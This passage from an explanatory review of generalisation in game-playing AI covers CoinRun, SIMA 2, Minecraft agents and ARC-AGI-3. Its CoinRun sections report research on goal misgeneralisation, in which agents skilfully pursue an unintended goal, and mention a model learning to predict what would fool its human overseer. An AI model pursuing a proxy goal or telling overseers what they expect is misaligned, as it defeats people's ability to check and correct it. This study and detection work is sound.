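The 7% loss for the pixel agent is surprising, since PPO collapsed on so many variants in the 2025 study. The two studies used different sets of games and measured the loss differently. The 7% is also an average of only the middle half of the results, which leaves out the worst collapses. ORBiT's 4% loss is therefore not evidence that it would perform well under the changes that made the earlier agents fail.

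ORBiT also has two advantages over an agent that learns from pixels. It reads the objects' positions from the game's memory without error, and the researchers choose which object to measure them from. In a separate chasing game, ORBiT caught its target 22.4 times per game when positions were measured from the player, but only 0.7 times when they were measured from an irrelevant moving object.

Relative positions don't remove every shortcut either. In Pong, ORBiT's input still includes the opponent's paddle, and as long as that paddle follows the ball, the agent can use the paddle's relative height to decide where to move.

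## CoinRun: an agent that learns the wrong goal

The Atari agents had practised on a single version of each game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game that gives agents far more variety by generating a new level for every attempt. The agents learned to play levels they had never seen. Other researchers then found that such an agent can cross a new level skilfully and still head for the wrong place.

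### Competence on unseen levels

In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle or a monster ends the attempt, and only the coin gives a reward. Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, of which about 2 million different levels were used in training. They trained every agent for 256 million time steps, then tested it, without further training, on new levels from the same generator.

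The table shows the share of levels each agent solved. The small network uses DQN's design, and the larger one uses IMPALA's.

| Levels in training | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA network, training levels | IMPALA network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
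| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all the levels they had practised but failed a third of the new ones. The IMPALA network's gap in success rate between practised and new levels shrank from 33 percentage points to 19 with 500 levels and 2 with 4,000, while the small network's gap was still 12 points with 4,000. The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 levels, and closing it took more than 64,000 levels.

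Cobbe and colleagues also tried regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data. They used 500 levels, few enough for memorising to be a serious problem. Penalising large weights (L2 regularisation) narrowed the gap, and so did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* reports that L2 had the bigger effect. Covering random patches of the screen with random colours also helped. Making the agent's actions more random helped most, although these agents trained for twice as long as those with L2. Combining several techniques was only slightly better than using one, so they may all address much the same problem.

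The researchers' next benchmark, Procgen, has 16 games with generated levels, including CoinRun. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the generators vary the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear. Training on varied levels widens an agent's domain from a few levels to everything the generator can produce.

Variety in training may matter more than a specialised training method. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) varied the physics of six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. It compared two ordinary methods, A2C and PPO, with two designed for generalisation, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt trains only on the practice runs with the lowest rewards, while RL² gives the agent a memory so that it can work out which version of the task it is facing.

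The ordinary methods generalised better overall. They performed fairly well with physics similar to that used in training, and less well with more extreme values. EPOpt did improve on PPO in tasks with continuous actions, but only with one of two network designs. RL² was hard to train, and might have done better with more computing power than the other methods had.

### What happens when the coin moves

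CoinRun's generator varies almost everything except the position of the coin, which is always at the right-hand end. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin and collected it only by accident.

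This is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, and the Atari agents' failure in Kangaroo resembled it. Koch and colleagues later adopted the term from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They counted such failures separately from attempts in which the agent died or got stuck, which show a loss of competence.

An agent's overall score can hide whether it learned the intended goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that kept moving right with random jumps collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

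Agents ignored the coin much less often when even a few training levels put it in a random place. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with random placement in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the agents ignored the coin less often as the share rose. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes 2% as enough to prevent the problem in CoinRun.

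An agent can fail worse in a new setting if it keeps its skills than if it loses them. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

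Improving an agent's skills may therefore not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans ahead. Predicting the effects of its actions more accurately would normally make it more reliable in new situations, but if it has the wrong goal, it could also become better at pursuing that goal.

### Why the reward can't separate the two goals

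Let R be a reward for collecting the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the end of the level. On ordinary CoinRun levels these happen at the same moment, so for every policy π:

expected R(π) = expected R′(π)

The training program would make the same adjustments whichever reward the designers had in mind, so the goal the agent learns depends on which is easiest to learn with its network and training method. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learns to move right because that is such a simple pattern of action. Testing on new levels doesn't reveal the problem if the coin is still on the right, so an agent with either goal could get a score like the 98% in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment.

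Correct labels can leave the same ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained on correct labels from a human engineer. The agent could learn to predict the correct label or to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies are perfect in training, but they give different answers in a case that would fool the engineer.

A few levels with a moved coin give the agent only a weak signal about which goal is right. If the coin moves in 2% of levels and an agent that ignores it still collects it 59% of the time, the agent loses at most 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the available reward. That was apparently enough in CoinRun, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a weak signal isn't always enough. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average. If the levels that distinguish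 the goals make up no more than a share ε of training, an agent with the wrong goal can meet this condition, because it loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each of these. The proof doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

Shah and colleagues found a case in which the reward did contain the relevant information. Their agent earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result, although shields had never earned it points. Agents trained on 100-step games didn't do this.

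### Whether "goal" is the right word

One could object that the CoinRun agent has no goal, only a habit of moving right. Some of Koch and colleagues' own results support this. Their agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept going in all 114 cases. The critic's estimates therefore fit a goal of reaching the wall, while the actor's moves fit a goal of moving right, so it is hard to name one goal for the whole agent.

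Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining goals through behaviour. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not its network represents the goal or has anything like a desire. By this definition, the CoinRun agent has the goal of getting as far right as possible. This description is useful because we can use it to predict that the agent will find a way past new obstacles, which an agent repeating a fixed sequence of button presses would not do.

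Koch and colleagues also tested a way to measure the difference. Given a path through a grid, their method estimates the probability that it came from an agent heading for some destination rather than a "device" that responds by a fixed rule to whatever is in front of it. The probability was more than 99.9% for paths they constructed to lead to the goal's old location, and about 7% for paths they constructed to wander mostly at random. But the method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and they did not apply it to CoinRun.

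There is now better evidence that talk of goals helps predict behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. Training had included only one object at a time, so nothing in it required consistent preferences. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score and modelled the choices like this:

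P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent even in situations they had never trained on, though this doesn't show how the networks produced those preferences.

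### Choosing levels by regret

Moving the coin in training fixes CoinRun, but a designer has to know that the coin's position matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to find the revealing levels automatically, using the agent's regret:

regret = best possible reward on the level − the agent's reward

Suppose a mouse has learned to go to the top left corner of a maze, where the cheese usually is. If the cheese is in the corner, the mouse gets it and the regret is 0. If the cheese is somewhere else within reach, the best possible reward is 1 and the mouse gets 0, so the regret is 1. The training program then picks more levels of this kind until the mouse learns to look for cheese. If walls make the cheese unreachable, the regret is 0 because no mouse could have done better. Picking levels by low reward alone could waste training time on these unsolvable levels.

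The aim, called minimax regret, is to minimise the agent's highest regret on any level. If the agent's regret is at most ε on every level, its average regret is at most ε on any mixture of those levels, including the mixture it meets after training. An agent that ignored reachable cheese could not meet this standard for a small ε.

In practice, the training program can only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it on three maze games. They varied the share of original training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary random sampling failed until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares.

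The most successful version edited levels to create similar ones and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It worked in all three games at every share above zero. But the exact calculation requires a program that can solve each level, which is feasible only in simple games. The more practical versions instead used the best reward the agent had achieved on the level. This estimate was poor in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests and only the chests give a reward. The agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so these versions underestimated the best possible reward and calculated a low regret. One regret-based method did worse in this game than random sampling.

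Regret also can't reveal a mistake on levels that the program never generates. When none of the original levels separated the two goals, the method worked only if the edits could create some that did. Designers therefore still have to let the cheese's position vary between levels, though they don't have to know in advance that it matters. They also need a reward that is correct on the unusual levels.

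### Detecting the wrong goal before it causes harm

If people could read an agent's policy, they might find the problem without a special test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, which trains a policy as a decision tree. In a small grid where the goal and patches of lava were fixed, people could see from the tree that the agent had learned a route for that layout instead of the general task. Tests confirmed this when the agent got stuck after the goal or the lava moved. But an agent that gets stuck has lost its competence, so this is not clearly goal misgeneralisation by Shah and colleagues' definition. A tree would also be much harder to read if its inputs were pixels, as in CoinRun.

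Brown and Young instead try to predict an agent's goal from its training history. Their agents usually paid more attention to an object's shape than to its colour. Koch and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to find a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem. No simple rule seems to determine which feature an agent will learn, but Brown and Young's model predicted their own agents' choices well using a few adjustable numbers.

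They also found that early goals can persist through later training. Agents trained to find one object and then another still valued features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features. Retraining an agent for a new purpose may therefore leave part of the old goal in place. Rebuilding a model from scratch, as Worldline does, avoids this.

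Another approach is to ask a person which goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues' agent, ACE, explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward. It then produced two candidate goals that both fitted its original training, and a person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After more practice with the chosen goal, ACE collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for a version that pursued both goals without asking anyone. The person's choice helped, but ACE also needed access to the new kind of level before the test. The method belongs to the researchers' company, Aligned AI, and they tested it only on CoinRun.

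### Whether the problem extends beyond small games

The moved coin is still a standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain goal misgeneralisation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that such examples are a poor guide to advanced AI because many depend on very simple systems. It points out that any current language model can explain why an agent shouldn't collect keys and ignore the chests.

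However, a model that understands a task may still fail to do it. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums with two unknown values. In each one, the model asked for the values before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", although its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values. This is a harmless mistake by a model from several years ago, far from the kind of failure that would make an advanced system dangerous. Shah and colleagues also note that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

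## Agents and language models trained on many games

The CoinRun agents practised on a large number of levels of one game. Other researchers have trained single networks on many games, in one case more than a thousand, partly to find out whether such an agent can play a game it has never seen. So far, the ability to use a keyboard and mouse and the knowledge already in the agents' underlying language models have carried over to new games much better than skill at a particular game has.

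### Why each game had its own network

A network that learns a second task can lose the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Imagine an agent with a single weight, w, which sets how strongly it pushes the joystick up when its target is above it. The first game needs w = 1. The second game has inverted controls and needs w = −1. The error in each game is the squared distance from the right value:

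error in game 1 = (w − 1)²

error in game 2 = (w + 1)²

Training on the first game brings w to 1. Training on the second then moves it to −1, which raises the error in the first game from 0 to 4. The second game's data contains nothing that would keep w at its old value.

Training on both games together doesn't solve the problem here. The lowest total error is at w = 0, where the agent never pushes the joystick and has an error of 1 in each game. A larger network can avoid this interference if its inputs distinguish the games, because it can then learn a different response for each.

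Forgetting can also affect abilities that have nothing to do with games. Google DeepMind built its game agent SIMA 2 by training Gemini, its language model, on gameplay. The technical report, *SIMA 2* (2025), gives the resulting change in three general test scores, as a percentage of the original model's score:

| Test | After training on recorded play | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
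| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If Gemini solved 60% of the mathematics problems, SIMA 2 would solve about 51%. The SIMA team calls the losses minor, which seems to understate them, although an AIME paper has only 15 questions and chance may account for part of the change. The losses occurred even though the team mixed the gameplay with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on, which they found crucial for keeping the model's abilities. They cite work on similar agents that lost the ability to hold a conversation when trained on actions alone.

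*Game2Player* (2026) contains an example of interference. The models in the study learned from recordings of two kinds of player. One was a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text and chose its moves from screenshots while the game was paused. The other was a program that pressed keys with precise timing. On GameWorld, a set of browser games outside the training collection, models made the most progress when trained on the program's recordings alone, reaching 36.8% with 4 billion parameters and 38.0% with 9 billion. Adding the vision-language model's recordings lowered the score. But on the project's own benchmark, those recordings helped more than the program's. They raised the smaller model's progress from 12.7% to 25.1%, while seven times as many examples from the program raised it only to 17.3%.

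Interference is not inevitable, since MAV learned four board games in one network with no apparent loss in its chess.

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One possible cause is that some units get stuck at 0. A common type of unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If training changes the unit's weights so much that its input is always negative, it outputs 0 for every screen. Small changes to its weights then don't affect its output, so training stops adjusting them, and the unit may never recover.

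Loss of plasticity may be one reason OpenAI Five ended up weaker than Rerun, the Dota 2 agent trained from scratch. But Rerun also had better settings, so we can't tell how much of the gap loss of plasticity explains.

### SIMA 2 on games it had never played

Several research groups have trained one network on many tasks. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Gato, a 2022 model that used one set of weights for Atari games, robot control and language. It also describes a model that trained on 41 Atari games and then needed further training on each of five others. In 2023, DeepMind's AdA learned to work out new tasks within a few attempts, but all the tasks took place in one kind of simulated world.

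SIMA 2's predecessor, SIMA 1, followed short instructions such as "climb the ladder" in several commercial games. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that, on average, an agent trained on all but one game did nearly as well on the missing game as an agent trained only on that game. Neither agent was close to human level, so the single-game agent was a low standard to match.

SIMA 2 sees the game as video and produces text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements, so it receives nothing that a human player would not see. The team built it in three stages:

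1. Start with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Gemini that is fast enough to play in real time.
2. Train it on recordings of people playing, together with the instructions they were following. A smaller set of examples adds reasoning and dialogue written by the larger Gemini Pro.
3. Use reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program can check, such as gathering wood.

SIMA 2's training covered three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*. In these games, SIMA 2 completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people who knew the games, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The tasks started from saved positions that were not in the training data, so they tested generalisation within familiar games.

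For a harder test, the team kept ASKA (a Viking survival game) and MineDojo (a set of tasks in Minecraft) out of training entirely. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's in both. SIMA 1 completed only two of the 50 types of Minecraft task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed 26. Each type came in 15 different worlds, and a type counted as completed even if the agent failed in most of them, so completing 26 types does not amount to a 52% success rate.

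People who had never played these games also did badly, succeeding on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 ASKA tasks. The SIMA team concludes that the agent is approaching the level of a person meeting these games for the first time, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people failed mostly by running out of time, while the agent failed by exploring poorly. The team had to measure first attempts because people learned so quickly that they were no longer beginners after two or three tasks. SIMA 2's network, by contrast, stays the same until someone trains it further.

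The team tested such training in ASKA without human play. One copy of Gemini set tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another copy of Gemini scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. The team then trained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeated the cycle. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2 at first scored at least 50, the passing mark, on fewer than a quarter, but by the end it passed all of them. Its average score rose above that of experienced players.

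Those scores may overstate the agent's ability, because the Gemini judge that measured success also guided the training. Better evidence comes from a separate run in which people instructed the improved agent to advance through the game. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. The team didn't report whether learning ASKA made the agent worse at its earlier games, so this part of the work doesn't show that it avoided forgetting.

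SIMA 2's self-training carried over between some places. After practicing in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates explorable 3D worlds, it improved on most of its tasks in natural scenes. The tasks were mainly to find an object and walk to it, which changes little between a candy shop and a forest.

### Broader training in newer agents

ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that also uses a keyboard and mouse, trained on more than 20,000 hours of gameplay along with other data. The agent roughly doubled the previous best success rate on Minecraft tasks and beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on tests in a shooting game. The paper describes its performance on 3D web games it hadn't seen as close to that of people playing for the first time.

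One of its training methods deals with a problem that every agent trained on recordings faces. Players hold a key down for many steps at a time, so more than 90% of recorded actions just repeat the one before. An agent can get most of them right by copying its own last action, without looking at the screen. The researchers therefore gave each action this weight in training:

weight = (1/2)^(k − 1)

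Here k is the number of steps in a row the action has lasted. The first step of a key press counts fully, the second counts as a half and the third as a quarter. Holding a key for ten steps adds up to about 2 instead of 10, so the moments when the player changes action have more influence.

When trained on less than 10 billion tokens (pieces of text or other data), agents that used a more specialised set of actions did at least as well in Minecraft as agents that used the shared keyboard and mouse controls. The shared controls helped by making it possible to combine data from many games, for a total of more than 500 billion tokens.

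Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained *NitroGen* on more than 1,000 games, the most of any agent discussed here. They automatically extracted players' actions from 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos and trained the model to imitate them. Unlike SIMA 2, NitroGen doesn't take language instructions, so users can't tell it what to do in a new game.

Several systems from 2026 generate their own practice instead:

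- **Player-1.** Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, trained a model by reinforcement learning in artificial games and found that a wider range of them improved transfer. With 16 such games, it reached 38.3% success on a set of Minecraft tasks, compared with 12.6% for the best rival they tested.
- **Game2Player.** Luo and colleagues report that 307 hours of play in 568 adapted web games raised a model's progress on GameWorld from 30.0% to 53.1%. That is well above the 38.0% in the comparison of data sources, so the two results must come from different settings.
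- **Script2Play.** In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a coding agent wrote the games, the tasks and a scripted teacher for each. A small model trained on 150 hours of this play did better than models trained on thousands of hours of human play, including in games built with software it had not trained on.

Training on a few games can be enough for a model to play a new one that is similar. Luo and colleagues describe a small model that learned from expert programs in two or three browser games. They then tested it on two other games without further training. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs on one and 24 of 30 on the other, compared with at most 19 and 12 for other methods. *Odysseus* (2026) reports a smaller gain for a model trained on five levels of *Super Mario Land*. On *Super Mario Bros.*, which has different levels and graphics but the same general idea, the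 model did 23.1% better than before training.

A language model that has practised on other games can sometimes complete short tasks in a game it has not seen. The computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues argue, in a paper described in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, that a language model will almost certainly fail at an unseen game, which is too strong a claim for such tasks. Longer tasks are harder, and the SIMA team names them as one of SIMA 2's main weaknesses.

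### What games add to a pretrained model

SIMA 2 succeeds by combining what Gemini learned from text and images with what it learned from games. To test the first part alone, the team gave Gemini models without the game training the same tasks in the ten training environments. Even after considerable work on the prompts, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and Pro at 7.0%. The models could presumably recognise a tree and say that an axe cuts it down, but they couldn't produce the well-timed key presses needed to do it.

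Other abilities clearly came from pretraining. SIMA 2 followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay data was all in English. It also understood a picture of an axe followed by a tree as a request to chop down a tree. In Minecraft, it could draw on what people have written about the game. ASKA is therefore a better test of transfer, since it first went on sale in June 2024.

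Gemini's contribution in the unseen games is harder to measure. SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in its training data and use of reinforcement learning as well as its language model, so its gain over SIMA 1 can't be credited to pretraining alone. The team also gives no score in ASKA or Minecraft for Gemini without SIMA 2's additional training.

The most direct evidence comes from a controlled study that Luo and colleagues describe. Researchers continued training pretrained models on games in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model. Early in training, the models improved in all kinds of worlds because they were learning to use the controls. Later, they improved only in the training worlds and related ones. More data mainly improved results in the training worlds. More variety helped in related worlds but brought limited gains in distant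 ones.

This pattern would explain why SIMA 2 could walk, open menus and pick things up in ASKA but struggled with the game's unusual crafting menu until it had practised. An agent can use what it has learned about moving a camera with a mouse in thousands of games, but knowing where a button is in one game's menu helps only in that game.

Broad training may also help in a way that a zero-shot test can't detect. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) examined models that predict the next frame of a game. The researchers trained each model on between two and 20 games, then tested it on five new ones. Before any further training, no model predicted more than 3% of frames exactly. After a little further training on 1,000 recorded steps of human play, the model that had started with 20 games predicted 35.3% of frames exactly, compared with 26.8% for the model that had started with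 two.

Part of that gain comes from the variety of games, not just more data. With roughly equal amounts of data, pretraining on 20 games gave 34.0% and pretraining on four gave 29.2%. But the researchers pretrained each model only once and had developed the further-training method while looking at these same five games, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

Game training also makes agents faster. In a test by Luo and colleagues on four sets of games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 when each game paused while it thought, but only 17.6 when the games kept running. Gamer, a much smaller model trained on about 2,400 hours of play, fell only from 33.9 to 29.5. GPT-5.6 Sol made better decisions, but too late. The SIMA team reduced this problem by letting Gemini Pro watch the game and issue occasional instructions, which SIMA 2 carried out.

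### Finishing Minecraft without game training

If a pretrained model mainly lacks control of the keyboard and mouse, giving it another way to act should help a lot. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, tested four copies of a general coding agent from Google DeepMind that was not built for Minecraft. Each agent controlled a player by writing short programs that used Mineflayer, a free programming library, which carried out basic actions such as walking to a point or digging up a block and returned the results as text.

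The agents had to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, starting with nothing in a randomly generated world. It took them 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The instructions contained no strategy, so the agents divided the work among themselves and shared notes on what they had learned. To find the underground fortress that leads to the dragon, one agent threw two objects that fly towards the fortress, recorded their paths and calculated where they would cross, which gave an estimate that was 43 metres off.

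The agents also adapted during the run, without any change to their networks. Early on, one of them discovered a fault in how Mineflayer crafts items and wrote a fix, which the team then used in 655 programs. After many hours of failed attacks on the dragon, another agent noticed that crystals on tall pillars kept healing it. The agents climbed stacks of dirt and destroyed all ten crystals. The agents stored what they learned as notes and code, so it couldn't overwrite an earlier skill, but a note about the dragon's crystals is no use in another game.

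This is strong evidence that a general model can complete a very long task in a complicated game, but weak evidence about unfamiliar games, because Gemini already knew Minecraft from its training data (Exame, *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft*, 2026). Mineflayer also provided information that isn't visible on a player's screen, and the game was set to Easy. Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, so the team's success rate is unknown.

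Other AI systems had already killed the dragon with more help. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* mentions a Claude Opus 5 agent that did so on Normal difficulty using 37 ready-made tools. The game knowledge built into such tools makes a large difference. Luo and colleagues describe a study of the dungeon game NetHack in which replacing basic actions with a library of ready-made skills nearly tripled how far a model got without training.

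### From games to mathematics

Games end with a clear result, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning. If the reasoning that wins games also solves other problems, training a language model on games could improve its mathematics. *Play to Generalize* (2025) tested this by using visual games to train a model that can process images. It reports that the model then did better on mathematics problems with pictures and on questions from many academic subjects. *SPIRAL* (2025) makes a similar case for self-play in zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

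Such transfer would be much broader than any AlphaZero achieved. A chess position and an algebra problem share no surface features, but a language model can work through both in words. It might learn from a game to consider each possible case in turn, or to check a plan before acting on it, and then do the same when solving an equation.

Other models trained on games have not become better at mathematics. After reinforcement learning on *Super Mario Land*, a version of Odysseus maintained its base model's level on three general tests, including one in visual mathematics. This is evidence against forgetting, but it doesn't suggest that the game taught the model to reason. SIMA 2 did worse than its base model on all three of its tests.

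SIMA 2's scores changed differently in its two stages of training. Training on recorded play cut its mathematics score to 74.5% of the original, and reinforcement learning in games then raised it to 84.6%, a relative gain of about 14%. During this second stage, its programming score fell by about 5% and its science score by about 4%. If practice in games improved reasoning in general, all three scores should have risen. The gain in mathematics may be a recovery of what the first stage had damaged, or partly chance.

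The games and training methods differ too much for these results to contradict one another directly. *Super Mario Land* rewards timing and a sense of distance, and a model can play it well without much reasoning in words. SIMA 2 learned mainly by imitating people's key presses. *Play to Generalize* also found that its results depended critically on the design of the prompt and the reward, so another team could train on the same games and see less benefit.

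### New abilities or old ones

When a model improves at mathematics after playing games, the training may have just brought out abilities that the model already had but seldom used, without teaching it any mathematics or any new way to reason. Reinforcement learning makes this plausible because it can reward a successful answer only after the model has produced one.

One way to check is to give the original model many attempts at the same problem. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over k attempts:

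P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem on a single attempt from 5% to 40%. The original model could already solve the problem, since it had a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If it had succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts, its chance over 50 would be 0.5%, and it would be more natural to say that training had taught it to solve the problem.

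The prompt's importance in *Play to Generalize* is consistent with the model already having the ability, since a prompt can describe how to reason but can't give the model much practice. A useful control would train the same model for equally long on a task that needs little reasoning but rewards answers in the same format. If the model's mathematics improved just as much, the games themselves would not be the cause.

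*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes an agent that trained on Minesweeper and then improved steadily as it played Frozen Lake, a game of crossing ice without falling through holes, even though its network was no longer changing. The researchers conclude that it had learned general reasoning and planning skills. However, a language model may be able to work out the rules of a simple game from experience without such training, so the agent's improvement has to be compared with that of the same model without the Minesweeper training.

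The case for new learning is stronger for keyboard and mouse control. Gemini Flash-Lite scored only 3.2% with careful prompting, so it needed more than the right instructions. Still, the early stage of training that helped in every kind of world may mostly have connected the controls to things the model already knew. A model that already understands maps, tools and instructions can start to use that knowledge once it learns basic controls, such as which key means "forward".

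## ARC-AGI-3: testing whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game

The Gemini agents that finished Minecraft knew a lot about the game before they started. To measure how well a system learns something new, researchers need games that nobody has written about, and a score that reflects learning as well as final skill. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released a set of such games, called ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. The best models scored below 1% at launch and close to 100% by September.

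### Why skill in one domain says little about generality

AlphaZero beat a champion chess program, but we can't tell from that result alone how well it would do at anything else. A program can play chess well because its designers wrote chess knowledge into it, because it practised on millions of games, or because it learns new games quickly. Its chess results can look the same in all three cases, but only quick learning would help it with an unfamiliar game.

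A failure to transfer seems more informative. A general learner would use what it knows to learn a new task faster, so a system that gains nothing from its earlier training is not a general learner. But it is easy to misjudge whether a system has failed in this way. A fraud detector cannot take a chess board as input, and agents had no time to practise on the altered Atari games, so neither case shows how well the system could learn. Even a clear failure shows only that the trained system is not general. The method that trained it may still be, since a general method such as DreamerV3's can produce specialists.

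### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of AI should measure learning instead of skill. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers can buy skill at any fixed task, either by building in the knowledge it requires or by supplying enough training data.
2. Skill bought in this way reflects the developers' work and the amount of data. It doesn't show how the system would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for.
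3. General intelligence is the ability to handle such tasks.
4. A measure of intelligence should therefore ask how efficiently a system gains skill at new tasks, given what it already knew and how much it practised.

The claim about what general intelligence means is the easiest to dispute because it is partly a choice of definition. Someone who only cares what a system can do today has little reason to accept it.

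Two programs might each win 80% of their games at a new board game, one after 10 games of practice and the other after 10,000. They would get the same score on a test of skill. But if the rules changed after every 1,000 games and both had to start again, the faster learner would play at that level for 990 of those games, while the slower one would never reach it.

What each program knew beforehand matters too. If the faster one had already played 5,000 games under nearly identical rules, it needed 5,010 games in total, and its advantage shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of two. Chollet's formula takes this into account. In simplified form, the score for one task is:

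efficiency = skill reached × difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the training examples reveal little of the solution. Intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can compute in general, so the formula is more useful for guiding test design than for scoring tests.

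### Two measures that reward breadth

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a different measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It adds up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Suppose there are only three environments, with K values of 2, 3 and 3, which give them weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A specialist that earns 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others scores 0.25. An agent that earns 0.6 in all three scores 0.30, even though the specialist does better in the simplest one.

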